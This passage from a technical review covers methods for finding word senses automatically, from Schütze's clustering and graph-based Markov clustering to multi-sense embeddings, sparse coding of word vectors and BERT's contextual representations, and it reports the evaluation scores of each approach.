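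Schütze's main purpose was to improve search. In an experiment with Jan Pedersen on about 170,000 newspaper articles, matching queries and documents by sense instead of by word raised average precision by 7.4 per cent. Using both words and senses raised it by 14.4 per cent. The program didn't need a dictionary or names for the senses, because it only had to determine whether two uses of a word had the same sense.

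The method finds senses for each word separately, so grouping the financial sense of *bank* with *lender* takes a further step.

### Dividing a word's neighbours

Dorow and Widdows (2003), in *Discovering Corpus-Specific Word Senses*, looked for an ambiguous word's senses among the words linked to it in a graph. They used the same kind of graph as Dorow's later work, built from lists of nouns in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. *Rat* and *printer* are both neighbours of *mouse*. Deleting *mouse* from the graph splits its neighbours into two groups, one for animals and one for electronic devices.

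*Wing* is more difficult because, after the program deletes it, *tail* still links the parts of a bird to the parts of a plane. Dorow and Widdows therefore used Markov clustering, which works because someone who follows links at random tends to stay within a densely linked area. The program computes the probability of getting from each word to each other word in a few steps. It then raises these probabilities to a power and rescales them, which favours the more likely routes. It repeats both operations until the routes between areas disappear, and the areas that remain are the clusters.

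In each round, Dorow and Widdows's program keeps only the cluster most strongly connected to the ambiguous word. It then removes that cluster's features, much as Pantel and Lin did, and builds a new neighbourhood from what remains. In a pilot test, the program found body parts and weapons for *arms*, and countries and garments for *jersey*. Dorow and Widdows published examples from this test but no scores. A related paper, *Using Curvature and Markov Clustering in Graphs for Lexical Acquisition*, describes a way to break up the whole graph by removing its hubs, which are words whose neighbours are mostly not linked to each other.

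Ustalov, Panchenko and Biemann (2017), in *Watset*, used divided neighbourhoods to cluster an entire vocabulary. They began with dictionaries of synonyms, in which *bank* may be linked to both *streambank* and *banking company*. The aim was to produce sets of words that share a meaning, as in WordNet. Watset works in three stages:

1. For each word, the program takes the word's neighbours, removes the word itself and applies a hard clustering method to the rest. Each resulting group stands for one sense, so *bank* becomes bank¹, bank² and so on.
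2. The words inside these groups are still ambiguous. If *building* appears in the group for bank², the program compares that group with the groups for each sense of *building* and links bank² to the sense with the most similar group.
3. The program now has a graph of senses instead of words, and applies a hard clustering method to it. When it removes the sense labels, *bank* appears in several clusters.

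The second stage distinguishes Watset from earlier graph methods, which divided each word's neighbourhood but did not join the results into one graph. Without this stage, bank² would be linked to every sense of *building*.

Ustalov and colleagues compared the resulting sets with two English and two Russian resources. They turned each set into pairs of synonyms and calculated an F-score, which combines the share of the program's pairs that were correct with the share of the correct pairs that it found:

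| Resource | Watset (best version) | Markov clustering of undivided words | Clique method of Palla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (English) | 0.327 | 0.314 | 0.225 |
| BabelNet (English) | 0.343 | 0.339 | 0.299 |
| YARN (Russian) | 0.430 | 0.420 | 0.110 |
| RuWordNet (Russian) | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.111 |

All the scores are low, largely because the resources cover different vocabularies. When Ustalov and colleagues scored YARN against RuWordNet, it reached only 0.163, although people had compiled both. The small gain from splitting words into senses before clustering is more striking, as is the worse result on RuWordNet. Ustalov and colleagues found that ordinary Markov clustering handled words with one sense well and made most of its mistakes around ambiguous ones. Most words in a dictionary have only one sense, so a score over the whole vocabulary may barely reflect how well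 Watset handles the ambiguous words it was meant to help.

The clique method did badly on these graphs because it produced clusters of thousands of words, which Ustalov and colleagues discarded before scoring. When Watset used Markov clustering in its first stage, it divided words into finer senses, and its last stage sometimes wrongly put unrelated senses of a word back together. A longer account, *Watset* (2018), presents the algorithm as a general way to cluster graphs and also uses it to group words by the type of situation they describe.

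### Artificial ambiguous words

To test these methods on real words, someone has to label the sense of each use. Pseudowords avoid that work. A researcher picks two words, such as *banana* and *door*, and replaces every occurrence of either with the invented word *banana/door*. The program then has to separate the two meanings, and the researcher can check its results against the original text.

Half of Schütze's test words were pseudowords made by combining two-word phrases, as in *heart disease/reserve board*. Phrases were used because they are less likely than single words to be ambiguous already. The same program scored 80.8 per cent on real words and 98.6 per cent on these pseudowords. Schütze thought this was because the phrases mostly belonged to clearly different topics, while a real sense, such as the "room" sense of *space*, covers many different uses. A good score on pseudowords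 is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the score for real words than as a prediction of it.

Cecchini, Riedl and Biemann (2017), in *Using Pseudowords for Algorithm Comparison*, built a much larger test. They chose 50 nouns with a single sense, ten from each of five frequency bands, and combined every possible pair to get 1,225 pseudowords. For each pseudoword, they used 105 million newspaper sentences to make two graphs of up to 500 neighbours each. One graph contained words that occur in similar grammatical contexts to the pseudoword, and the other contained words that occur in the same sentences as it.

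The rarer word often lost all its own neighbours before clustering began. When one noun came from the rarest band and the other from the most common, one of the two had none left in 72 of 100 similarity graphs and 84 of 100 co-occurrence graphs. This never happened when both nouns came from the same band. A program can't recover a sense by dividing neighbours if none of them belong to that sense. Rebuilding the neighbourhood after each discovery, as Dorow and Widdows did, might help, but Cecchini and colleagues did not test it. They also left the cases where a word had no neighbours out of their scores, so the averages make the task look easier than it is.

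Their measure finds the cluster that best matches each of the two nouns, scores both clusters for purity and completeness, and averages the results. A program that puts everything in one cluster can't score above 50. On the similarity graphs, such a program scored 41.1, while Markov clustering scored 72.4 and Chinese Whispers 73.9. On the co-occurrence graphs, Markov clustering did best with 39.3, barely above the 38.8 for a single cluster, and Chinese Whispers scored 25.6. Chinese Whispers may have led on the similarity graphs partly because Cecchini and colleagues had accepted only nouns for which it found a single cluster.

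They also showed how much the choice of measure matters. BCubed, a common measure of clustering quality, gave the single cluster 90.5 on the co-occurrence graphs, more than any real method. When nearly all the neighbours belong to one sense, a method can score well on BCubed without finding the other. Normalised mutual information, another common measure, has the opposite bias and favours many small clusters.

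### Whether a word has a fixed list of senses

All these tests assume there is a right answer. In *I don't believe in word senses*, Kilgarriff (1997) argued that a word has senses only relative to a task, so no single list of senses is right for every task. The title is a remark by Sue Atkins that Emerson later quoted.

Kilgarriff accepted that *bank* is ambiguous, but considered *bike* a different case. Oiling a bike involves its moving parts and drying it involves its frame and saddle, but these are aspects of one meaning. Many words fall between these two cases. Planting beans and cooking beans might involve two senses of *bean* or only one. Kilgarriff found such examples by comparing four dictionaries for learners of English and picking out words that one team of editors had divided into senses and another had not.

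Kilgarriff argued that linguists' tests for ambiguity work only when the answer is already clear. One test uses sentences like "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes", which can't mean that one woman brought a fish and the other a weapon. This confirms that *pike* is ambiguous. But people who are unsure whether *bean* has two senses will also be unsure whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" can mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food. The test also fails when the two uses need different grammar, and an ingenious researcher can often think of a situation that makes a doubtful sentence acceptable.

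Kilgarriff treats the recorded uses of a word as the basic facts. A dictionary-maker groups them for some purpose, and a different purpose may lead to different groups. He writes that "in the absence of such purposes, word senses do not exist." A companion paper, *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*, adds that dictionaries serve human purposes such as settling disputes about what a word means, so there is no reason to expect their lists of senses to suit a computer program.

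The objection applies to some words more than others. In *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability*, McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk (2016) start from the view that word meanings range from clear ambiguity to vague variation within one general meaning, and that some words' uses are much easier to divide than others'. They measure where a word lies on this range by how readily its uses form clusters. One of their approaches applies existing measures of the quality of the best *k*-means clustering of the uses. The other uses paraphrases and translations that people supplied for the same uses. If grouping the uses by paraphrase produces much the same groups as grouping them by translation, the groups are less likely to be a product of the method.

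Some check of this kind is necessary because clustering programs produce groups whether or not the data contain any. If a researcher sets *k*-means to find two clusters, it will return two even when a word's uses vary gradually, with no clear boundary between them.

If a word's senses depend on a purpose, the claim that ambiguous words distort clusters is weaker, though only for some words, because we can't call a cluster distorted without saying what it is for. A cluster in which *school* and *hospital* mix institutions with buildings may be fine for a search engine but useless to someone compiling a list of buildings. The claim is much more secure for homonyms, because part of it can be checked without a list of senses. For example, deleting *mouse* from the graph shows that *rat* and *printer* are connected only through it. The scores against WordNet are less secure, since they partly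 measure how far a program's output differs from the judgments of the people who wrote WordNet.

Defenders of sense induction can accept much of Kilgarriff's argument. Schütze regarded the number of clusters as adjustable. With two clusters, the program divides *space* into outer space and room, and with ten it also separates office space from exhibition space. Such distinctions can improve search even if no dictionary lists them. This approach is close to Kilgarriff's own idea of senses as groups of recorded uses. Pantel and Lin treated the faults of dictionaries as a reason to find senses automatically. WordNet at the time included *computer* in the sense of a person who computes, so a search engine that used it might add *reckoner* to a query about computers. It also lacked the sense of *dialog* common in software manuals. Cecchini and colleagues argued more cautiously that a method should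 first succeed on unrelated senses, where the right answer is clear.

With these approaches, someone still has to decide how finely to divide a word. Schütze's program must be given the number of clusters. Markov clustering does not require this number, but Dorow and Widdows found that its settings have much the same effect. A low power in the rescaling step works well for homonyms but merges closely related senses. A single setting for a whole vocabulary is therefore likely to divide some words too finely and others not finely enough.

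## Word embeddings as sums of senses

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns word vectors by training instead of counting. These learned vectors, known as word embeddings, usually have 50 to 300 dimensions, far fewer than count vectors. But each word type still has only one vector, so the money and river uses of *bank* share it.

In Skip-gram, one of the two versions of word2vec, the program estimates the probability that word *c* appears near word *w* as

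1 / (1 + exp(−v(w) · v(c)))

where v(w) and v(c) are the two words' vectors. The vectors start out random. As the program moves through a text, it adjusts them to raise this probability for words that do appear near each other and to lower it for words drawn at random. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, because they have to predict the same neighbours. Each occurrence of *plant* adjusts the same vector, whether the sentence is about pollen or a refinery.

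Neelakantan et al. (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, argued that giving a word with several senses a single vector also distorts the vectors of other words. If training places *plant* near both *pollen* and *refinery*, it also pulls those two together, because the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances from *plant*.

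### The neighbours of an ambiguous word

In practice, an ambiguous word is often close to words for only one of its senses. In Skip-gram vectors that Neelakantan and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of *fox* were all television channels, such as *abc* and *nbc*, and those of *rock* all concerned music. The neighbours of *apple* were more mixed: *blackberry*, *macintosh*, *acorn*, *pear* and *plum*. *Blackberry* and *acorn* also name both plant parts and computer or phone makers, so they may be close to *apple* partly because they are ambiguous in the same way.

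In *Polysemy Detection in Distributed Representation of Word Sense* (2017), Oomoto, Oikawa and colleagues found the same dominance of the main sense. Their text was all in lower case, so *may* stood for both the auxiliary verb and the month. Its four nearest neighbours were *can*, *should*, *might* and *will*, although every other month had only months as neighbours.

The month sense of *may* had still affected the word's vector. Oomoto and colleagues measured how closely the vectors of a word and its four neighbours align. They divided the length of the sum of the five vectors by the sum of the vectors' lengths, which gives 1 when all five directions are identical. The result was 0.892 for *may* and between 0.918 and 0.927 for its neighbours, a large enough gap for their statistical test to mark *may* as ambiguous. The test missed *march* and *august*, perhaps because their other senses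 are rare in an encyclopedia. It also flagged *james*, which people had judged unambiguous, possibly because the James River came up often in the text.

Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) argued in *Topology of Word Embeddings* that ambiguous words violate the common assumption that word vectors lie near a manifold. A manifold is a space that looks flat around every point when seen from close enough, like the surface of a ball. In an imagined space of meanings, a birthmark and a spy are far apart. English uses *mole* for both, so the space of words joins the two points into one. Jakubowski and colleagues call the result a pinched manifold, and the joined point a singular point. Removing that point separates the regions that met there, much as Dorow and Widdows separated the neighbours of *mouse* by deleting it from their graph.

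To test the pinched-manifold idea, Jakubowski and colleagues took a word's 50 nearest neighbours, noted the direction of each from the word, and measured how far those directions fell into separate groups. The method amounts to single-link clustering at every possible cut-off. The score correlated at 0.42 with the number of senses that people had distinguished for 100 test words, but at only 0.09 with the number of senses in WordNet for 62,049 words. They attributed the drop to WordNet's very fine distinctions and to their small training text. The pinched manifold is therefore a useful picture of what ambiguity does, but it has only moderate support from the test words and very little from the wider vocabulary.

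A word's embedding may be a sum of several senses even when its list of nearest neighbours contains only one of them. The words for a rarer sense may form a separate region, too far away to appear among the nearest few. When Jakubowski and colleagues clustered a word's neighbours to find its senses, they got their best results with 5,000 neighbours.

Beekhuizen, Armstrong and Stevenson (2021), in *Probing Lexical Ambiguity*, compared the vectors of 5,415 English words with those of the words in their dictionary definitions. They expected words with one sense to be closest to their definitions, words with related senses to be further away, and homonyms to be furthest, because a homonym's vector has to lie between the regions of its unrelated meanings. Only some of the embeddings they tested showed all these differences. A single vector can thus carry information about how many senses a word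 has and whether they are related.

### Several vectors for one word

One remedy is to give each word several vectors. Reisinger and Mooney (2010) had already done this with count vectors in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*. Like Schütze, they clustered the occurrences of each word, and they used the average of each cluster as one of the word's vectors. To compare two words, they either averaged the cosines between all pairs of vectors, one from each word, or took the highest cosine, which suits words that share only one sense, such as *bat* and *club*.

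They tested the vectors on WordSim-353, 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The usual score is the rank correlation between the program's similarities and the human ratings, multiplied by 100. With Wikipedia text and their better weighting of the counts, one vector per word scored 53, five scored 69, and 20 or 50 scored 76.

Reisinger and Mooney also asked people to choose between the near-synonyms that the two kinds of vectors gave for a word in a sentence. People had no clear preference when the sentence used the word's main sense, but they preferred the near-synonyms from multiple vectors when it used a rarer one. For *cell* in a sentence about a prisoner's cell, the single vector gave *protein* and the multiple vectors gave *incarcerated*.

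Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012) applied the idea to learned embeddings in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*. They first trained one vector per word, with a neural network that used both the nearby words and the whole document. They then represented each occurrence of a word as a weighted average of the vectors of the ten words around it, and grouped each word's occurrences into ten clusters with a version of *k*-means. They relabelled the text by cluster, so that *bank* became *bank*₁, *bank*₂ and so on, and trained a vector for each label. The nearest neighbours of one *bank* were *corporation*, *insurance* and *company*, and those of another were *shore*, *coast* and *direction*.

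People had rated the WordSim pairs without seeing the words in sentences, so Huang and colleagues built a new test, later known as SCWS, in which each word appears in a sentence. With one vector per word, their model scored 58.6. Using several vectors per word and averaging the similarity over all pairs, with one vector from each word, raised the score to 62.8. Giving more weight to the vectors that fitted the sentences raised it to 65.7. But count vectors scored 62.5 with one per word and about 60 with several.

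Neelakantan and colleagues did the clustering and the training together. For each word, their program keeps three sense vectors, each with a centre that represents its typical context. At each occurrence, it averages the general-purpose vectors of the surrounding words, finds the nearest centre, and updates only that centre and its sense vector. A second version adds a new sense whenever an occurrence's context is too far from every existing centre, so the number of senses can vary.

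Training took between one and six hours on a corpus of nearly a billion words, compared with a week for the method of Huang and colleagues. The first version always produced three senses, whether or not a word had that many. Two of its three lists for *rock* were about stone and landscape. The second version gave *fox* one list of animals and one of broadcasters.

### Gains from random senses

Senses might not explain all of the improvement that Reisinger and Mooney found. Few words have 50 senses, yet 50 vectors per word did as well as 20. They also averaged the similarities between all pairs of individual occurrences, without any clustering, and this scored 60, compared with 53 for a single vector.

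In *Coming to Your Senses*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018) tested directly whether separating senses improves similarity scores. They compared single vectors for words with separate vectors for each sense, using texts in which the correct senses were known. One was OntoNotes, a collection of 1.5 million words in which people had labelled the senses of many words. The others were versions of Wikipedia in which they had merged pairs of words into pseudowords. The sense vectors did worse in every comparison. On OntoNotes, the WordSim score fell from 44.7 to 41.3 and the SCWS score from 64.0 to 62.6. With randomly paired words in Wikipedia, the SCWS score fell from 64.3 to 55.2.

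They then assigned occurrences to senses at random. If earlier gains had come from finding real senses, random ones should have removed them. Dubossarsky and colleagues applied this control to ordinary Skip-gram vectors and to two existing methods. One came from Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, and finds senses by clustering. The other, by Mancini and colleagues, takes them from a lexical database. For these two methods, the control shuffled the sense labels that the original method had produced. The SCWS scores were:

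| Method | Original senses: one vector | Original senses: several | Random senses: one vector | Random senses: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | – | – | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| Li and Jurafsky | 58.9 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 |
| Mancini | 57.2 | 62.1 | 62.4 | 65.2 |

Random senses gave Skip-gram a gain of 1.6 points, almost the same as the 1.7 that Neelakantan and colleagues had reported for their senses. The control reproduced only part of the gain for Mancini's method, which improved by 4.9 points with its original senses and 2.8 with random ones. On WordSim, random senses did not improve ordinary Skip-gram, but the other two methods gained about as much from random senses as from their own.

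Dubossarsky and colleagues suggested that dividing a word's occurrences has a purely statistical benefit. A single vector is an average over many contexts, and the similarity of two averages differs from the average similarity of the contexts:

E[X · Y] = E[X] · E[Y] + covariance of X and Y

Here X and Y are vectors for individual contexts of the two words, and E means the average. They suggested, as a partial explanation, that comparing several vectors might recover some of the missing covariance. This doesn't quite fit the usual score, which averages over all pairs of vectors instead of matched pairs and so gives the product of the two averages, without the covariance. The result of the control doesn't depend on this explanation.

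The result undermines the averaged similarity scores as evidence that these methods capture senses. Dubossarsky and colleagues stressed that it does not show that the vectors fail to capture them. The control did not test the additional gain that Huang and colleagues got by weighting vectors to fit the sentence, or people's preference for Reisinger and Mooney's synonyms for rarer senses. Grouping occurrences at random would also be unlikely to produce one vector for *bank* near *insurance* and another near *shore*.

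When Li and Jurafsky controlled for the number of dimensions in tests on practical tasks, they found that using multiple vectors per word helped to identify parts of speech and relations between words' meanings, but not to recognise names or judge whether a text was positive or negative.

### The vector of a merged word

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that a word's senses could often be recovered from its single, finished vector. All the methods above are based on the assumption that this is impossible, so they go back to the text to separate the senses.

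They first tested what happens to the vectors of two words when the words are merged into one. They made pseudowords from 100 random pairs of words, trained a vector for each pseudoword while keeping all other word vectors fixed, and compared it with the vectors of the two original words. The vectors had 300 dimensions and were trained on three billion words of Wikipedia.

The new vector was nearly a weighted sum of the old ones:

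v(new) ≈ α × v(word 1) + β × v(word 2)

Sums of this form make up a plane, and the cosine between the new vector and that plane was 0.97 on average. For a random vector in 300 dimensions, it would be about 0.08. Training adjusts the vectors in a complicated, non-linear way, so there is no obvious reason to expect a simple sum.

The weight α of the more common word was about 1. The weight of the rarer word fell with the logarithm of *r*, the number of times more common the first word was:

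β ≈ 1 − 0.5 × log₁₀ r

So β is about 0.5 for a word ten times rarer and 0.15 for one 50 times rarer. It reaches zero at a ratio of 100, where the formula stops being meaningful. Individual pairs varied considerably around this line.

This slow decline makes a large difference to rare senses. In the earlier arithmetic for *plant*, a sense that accounted for one use in ten had a cosine of only 0.11 with the pooled vector. With the same frequencies, *r* is 9 and β is 0.52. If the two sense vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the rarer one then has a cosine of 0.46 with the word's vector.

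The logarithm comes from what the embeddings are trained to fit. The dot product of two word vectors approximates their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(x, w) = log [ Pr(x, w) / (Pr(x) × Pr(w)) ]

If *pollen* appears only near the flora sense of *plant*, adding nine factory uses for every flora use leaves Pr(*pollen*, *plant*) unchanged but makes *plant* ten times as frequent. The PMI is the natural logarithm of a fraction that falls to a tenth, so it drops by only 2.3, for example from 6 to 3.7. For a word that appears only near the factory sense, the PMI is just 0.1 lower than if *plant* had only that sense. Arora and colleagues showed that the vector that best fits these reduced values is approximately the sum of the two original vectors, each scaled down slightly in proportion to the drop.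 Their derivation assumes that the two words have almost no neighbours in common.

The final version of the paper, published in 2018, contains a theorem in which each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences, so a sense that accounts for one in ten uses has a weight of 0.1. The vector is a sum in both accounts, but the weight of a rare sense differs between them.

### Atoms of discourse

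Any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so knowing that the vector of *tie* is a sum is not enough to identify the parts. Arora and colleagues used other words to narrow down the possibilities. The clothing sense of *tie* should resemble *trousers* and *blouse*, so a part that also appears in the sums for those words is a good candidate for that sense.

The reasoning depends on a model of how text comes about. At each point in a text there is a topic, which Arora and colleagues call a discourse and represent as a direction *c* in the space of word vectors. The probability of a word is higher the better its vector matches that direction:

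Pr(w | c) ∝ exp(c · v(w))

A discourse about clothing makes *trousers*, *blouse* and the clothing sense of *tie* likely, and its direction can be used as the vector for that sense.

To find such directions, they used sparse coding, a technique that researchers had earlier applied to images and to models of the brain. It looks for a set of *m* unit vectors A₁, …, Aₘ, here called atoms of discourse, such that every word vector is approximately a sum of a few of them:

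v(w) = Σ α(w, j) × Aⱼ + η(w)

The sum runs over all the atoms, but at most *k* of the weights α(w, j) may differ from zero for any one word. The remainder η(w) is whatever the chosen atoms fail to reproduce. The program looks for atoms and weights that minimise the total squared length of these remainders:

Σ | v(w) − Σ α(w, j) × Aⱼ |²

The outer sum runs over all words. The program starts with randomly chosen word vectors as atoms. It selects at most *k* atoms for each word, adjusts the atoms to fit the words that use them, and repeats these two steps. Arora and colleagues used about 2,000 atoms for some 60,000 words and allowed at most five atoms per word.

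If *k* were 1, each word would belong to a single atom and the method would be a form of hard clustering, much like *k*-means. With a larger *k*, a word can belong to several clusters. Unlike the memberships of Pereira and colleagues, the weights do not have to add up to 1.

The five atoms for *tie* were close to these words:

| Nearest words | Plausible sense of *tie* |
|---|---|
| *trousers*, *blouse*, *waistcoat* | clothing |
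| *season*, *teams*, *winning* | sports match |
| *scoreline*, *goalless*, *equaliser* | drawn match |
| *wires*, *cables*, *wiring* | fastening |
| *operatic*, *soprano*, *mezzo* | none obvious |

Arora and colleagues noted that the last one or two atoms for a word were often mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, *bank* had five atoms. One was near *hsbc* and *citibank*, and another was near *river* and *tributaries*. The other three were near *believe* and *own*, *masjid* and *bazar*, and *hermetic* and *occult*.

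The atoms were fairly stable. When Arora and colleagues ran the program five times from different starting points, about two thirds of the atoms in one run had near-duplicates in the others. They judged about 10 per cent of the atoms meaningless, including some that consisted of the user names of Wikipedia editors or the surnames of people called Albert.

### How well the senses were recovered

To measure the results, Arora and colleagues devised a test modelled on a police line-up. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 WordNet senses in total, and students described each sense with eight related words. The program received a word and 20 of these descriptions, some for the word's own senses and the rest for randomly chosen senses of other words, and had to pick out the ones that belonged to the word.

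When the program picked four descriptions, 63 per cent of its choices were correct, and it found 70 per cent of the true senses. Random choices would have been correct about 18 per cent of the time. Native English speakers scored between 75 and 90 per cent on both measures, while non-native speakers did about as well as the program. Most of the incorrect options were about unrelated topics, so the test provides little evidence on whether the atoms separate closely related senses.

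In a harder comparison, Jakubowski and colleagues tested several methods on data from a 2010 contest in which programs had to group 8,915 occurrences of 100 ambiguous words by sense. Their own method clustered a word's neighbours and assigned each occurrence to the cluster that shared the most words with the surrounding text.

| Method | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest contest entry | 0.157 | 0.498 |
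| Jakubowski and colleagues | 0.175 | 0.420 |
| Arora and colleagues, *k* = 5 | 0.115 | 0.464 |
| Arora and colleagues, *k* = 2 | 0.061 | 0.586 |
| All occurrences in one cluster | 0.000 | 0.634 |
| Each occurrence in its own cluster | 0.317 | 0.090 |

The two measures have opposite biases, so a different useless method scores highest on each. Jakubowski and colleagues therefore multiplied the two scores. On this combined score, sparse coding did better than both useless methods but worse than the strongest contest entry, even though sparse coding used vectors from much more text.

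### When the mixture cannot be undone

Sparse coding made it possible to separate a word's senses using only the trained word vectors. The separation fails when the rest of the vocabulary lacks the structure it depends on. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to apply the same idea to neural network activations.

A sense can be recovered only if other words share its topic. With 2,000 atoms and up to five per word, each atom is used for about 150 words on average, so a sense that resembles only a few other words is unlikely to get its own atom. Very rare senses are also hard to recover, because they contribute so little to the word's vector that noise can hide them.

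The method has trouble with related senses even when they are common. Two discourses look much the same to human readers when their cosine is 0.85 or more, so the method is better suited to homonyms than to a word like *school*. Senses that always occur in the same combination are even harder to separate. If plenty of words like *horse* and *beef* require separate atoms for animals and meat, the program can represent *chicken* as a combination of those two. But if nearly every word in a group mixes the same two senses in similar proportions, as *school*, *hospital* and *university* might, one atom for the mixture fits them just as well, and the objective gives no reason to split it.

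Because the number of atoms per word is limited to five, a word with more than five senses must lose some, and a word with one or two tends to pick up irrelevant atoms, as *bank* did. Arora and colleagues tried letting the limit depend on a word's frequency, but this didn't help. They suggested that a person could look through the 20 atoms closest to a word and choose the real senses, which would recover many that the top five had missed. The method also worked better for nouns than for other parts of speech.

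A successful decomposition doesn't necessarily divide a word into senses. Two of the atoms for *tie* concern sport, and a dictionary might put both under one sense. Arora and colleagues also applied sparse coding to the atoms, and the atom for biochemistry was roughly a sum of biology and chemistry, although the word *biochemistry* has only one sense. A vector that splits neatly into parts may therefore belong to a word with several senses or to one whose single sense covers several topics.

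The atoms also describe only the word type. They can include a money sense and a river sense for *bank*, but a program still needs the surrounding words to tell which sense a particular sentence uses.

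## Whether activations in context keep senses apart

In 2018, researchers released ELMo and BERT, two language models that compute a new vector for a word every time it occurs. A clustering program can therefore put the money and river uses of *bank* in different groups, which was not possible with word2vec because it gives each word a single vector.

There were good reasons to think that clustering activations in context would solve the problem of ambiguous words. Each occurrence of a word normally belongs in only one cluster. Schütze grouped occurrences in the 1990s by adding up the vectors of nearby words, but these sums captured little beyond the topic. A neural network can learn which of the surrounding words matter. It must also distinguish senses, since a model that treats a *bank* that lends money like the *bank* of a river will predict the wrong words. If its vectors reflect the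 sense, uses of *bank* for a lender should end up near *lender*, and even hard clustering should find the senses without a dictionary.

The argument holds only if a word's vectors differ more between senses than within one, and a clustering program can find the boundary by itself. For a model that processes text from left to right, the words that determine the sense must also come before the ambiguous word.

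### How BERT's vectors vary with sense

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, describe two early studies of these vectors. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a left-to-right model. The comparison used a measure called self-similarity, which is the average cosine between a word's occurrences at one layer:

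SelfSim(w) = average of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of different occurrences i and j

In word2vec, every word has a self-similarity of 1 because its vector never changes. In the newer models, self-similarity was lower in layers where the context had more influence. But Ethayarajh found that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine. The effect was particularly strong in the last layers of GPT-2. A cosine of 0.9 between two uses of *bank* therefore means little unless we know the usual cosine between *bank* and an unrelated word.

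A word's vectors can vary for many reasons besides its sense, and Ethayarajh did not examine meaning. Wiedemann and colleagues (2019) did, using text in which people had labelled the senses. According to Garí Soler and Apidianaki, this work showed that BERT arranges a word's uses in a way that reflects the labelled senses, and that a program can use labelled examples to identify the sense of a new occurrence. Clustering is harder because there are no labelled examples to indicate which differences matter.

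Garí Soler and Apidianaki studied 418 English words with one sense in WordNet and 418 with several. They took sentences containing these words from SemCor, a collection of texts labelled with WordNet senses. For each ambiguous word they made three sets of ten sentences. One set used the word in a single sense, another was a random sample, and the third covered as many senses as possible.

Words with only one sense had the highest self-similarity. Among the ambiguous words, it was highest in the single-sense sets, lower in the random samples and lowest in the sets with many senses. This order held in every layer of BERT, so its vectors do vary with sense. Yet the vectors for *room* in the sense of a chamber were less alike than those for an unambiguous word such as *hotel*. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that ambiguous words appeared in more varied contexts in BERT's training data. This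 extra variation could lead a clustering program to split one sense into several.

Word frequency might explain some of these results, since common words tend to have more senses. A classifier given only a word's frequency distinguished ambiguous words from unambiguous ones with 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for one that used BERT's self-similarity and 79 per cent for one that used all the individual cosines. However, words with more senses still had lower self-similarity when Garí Soler and Apidianaki compared groups matched for frequency.

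Garí Soler and Apidianaki also studied which words have uses that fall into clear groups. The uses of *rock* divide easily into stone and music, but *book* is harder, because reading a book concerns its content and buying one concerns the object. The test data had 56 words with ten uses each, and people had rated how similar in meaning each pair of uses was. The researchers clustered BERT's vectors for each word and calculated the silhouette score, which is high when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. Words with high scores tended to be the ones on which the raters agreed most, with a correlation of 0.69. When the clusters came from the human ratings instead, the correlation was 0.80. The 0.69 is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the BERT layer that did best on these 56 words.

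In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) found a similar difference between homonyms and words with related senses. They wrote short sentences that made the sense clear, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain". In the last layer of BERT Large, two uses of a word in unrelated senses had an average cosine similarity of 0.44. Two uses in related senses averaged 0.72, only slightly less than the 0.79 for the same words used twice in one sense.

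Haber and Poesio's clustering of the vectors separated the ammunition sense of *magazine* from its three publishing senses. But it split uses of *newspaper* that refer to its content between the company and the paper object, and it consistently failed to separate the drink and container senses of words such as *milk* and *wine*. BERT therefore largely keeps the senses of homonyms apart in clear sentences, but is much worse at separating related senses.

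### One cluster for every word

Most tests of word sense induction, the task of finding a word's senses by grouping its occurrences, contain an unusually high share of ambiguous words. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, argue that this hides part of the problem, because a program also has to discover which words have only one sense. They built a test from SemCor that kept the natural proportion of ambiguous words. They randomly chose nouns, verbs and adjectives that appeared at least twice, and included all their occurrences. The half they used for development had 15,308 occurrences of 1,271 words, with an average of 1.94 senses per word, compared with 3.79 in the 2010 contest that Jakubowski and colleagues used.

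Their main measure was F-B³, the combined form of BCubed, which Cecchini and colleagues had found can favour a single cluster. For each occurrence, precision is the share of its cluster that has the same sense. Recall is the share of all uses in that sense that the cluster contains. The score averages each over the occurrences and combines the averages:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

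Suppose a word occurs ten times, seven times in one sense and three in another. If a program puts all ten uses in one cluster, precision is 0.7 for seven of them and 0.3 for the other three, which averages 0.58. Recall is 1, so F is 0.73. If another program gives the rarer sense its own cluster but wrongly includes two uses of the common sense, precision rises to 0.76 and recall falls to 0.71. F is then 0.74, so the two mistakes cancel almost all the benefit of finding the second sense.

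For a word with only one sense, any division lowers the score. Splitting ten uses of such a word into two equal clusters reduces F from 1 to 0.67, a bigger loss than the 0.27 that a perfect division of the other word would gain. Many words in ordinary text have only one sense, and most others have a dominant one. In Garí Soler and Apidianaki's random samples, the most common sense accounted for 71 per cent of an ambiguous word's uses on average. A program therefore has to divide words accurately and sparingly to score higher than one that puts all of each word's uses in a single cluster.

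None of the unsupervised methods managed it on the development data as a whole:

| Method | F-B³ |
|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 73.6 |
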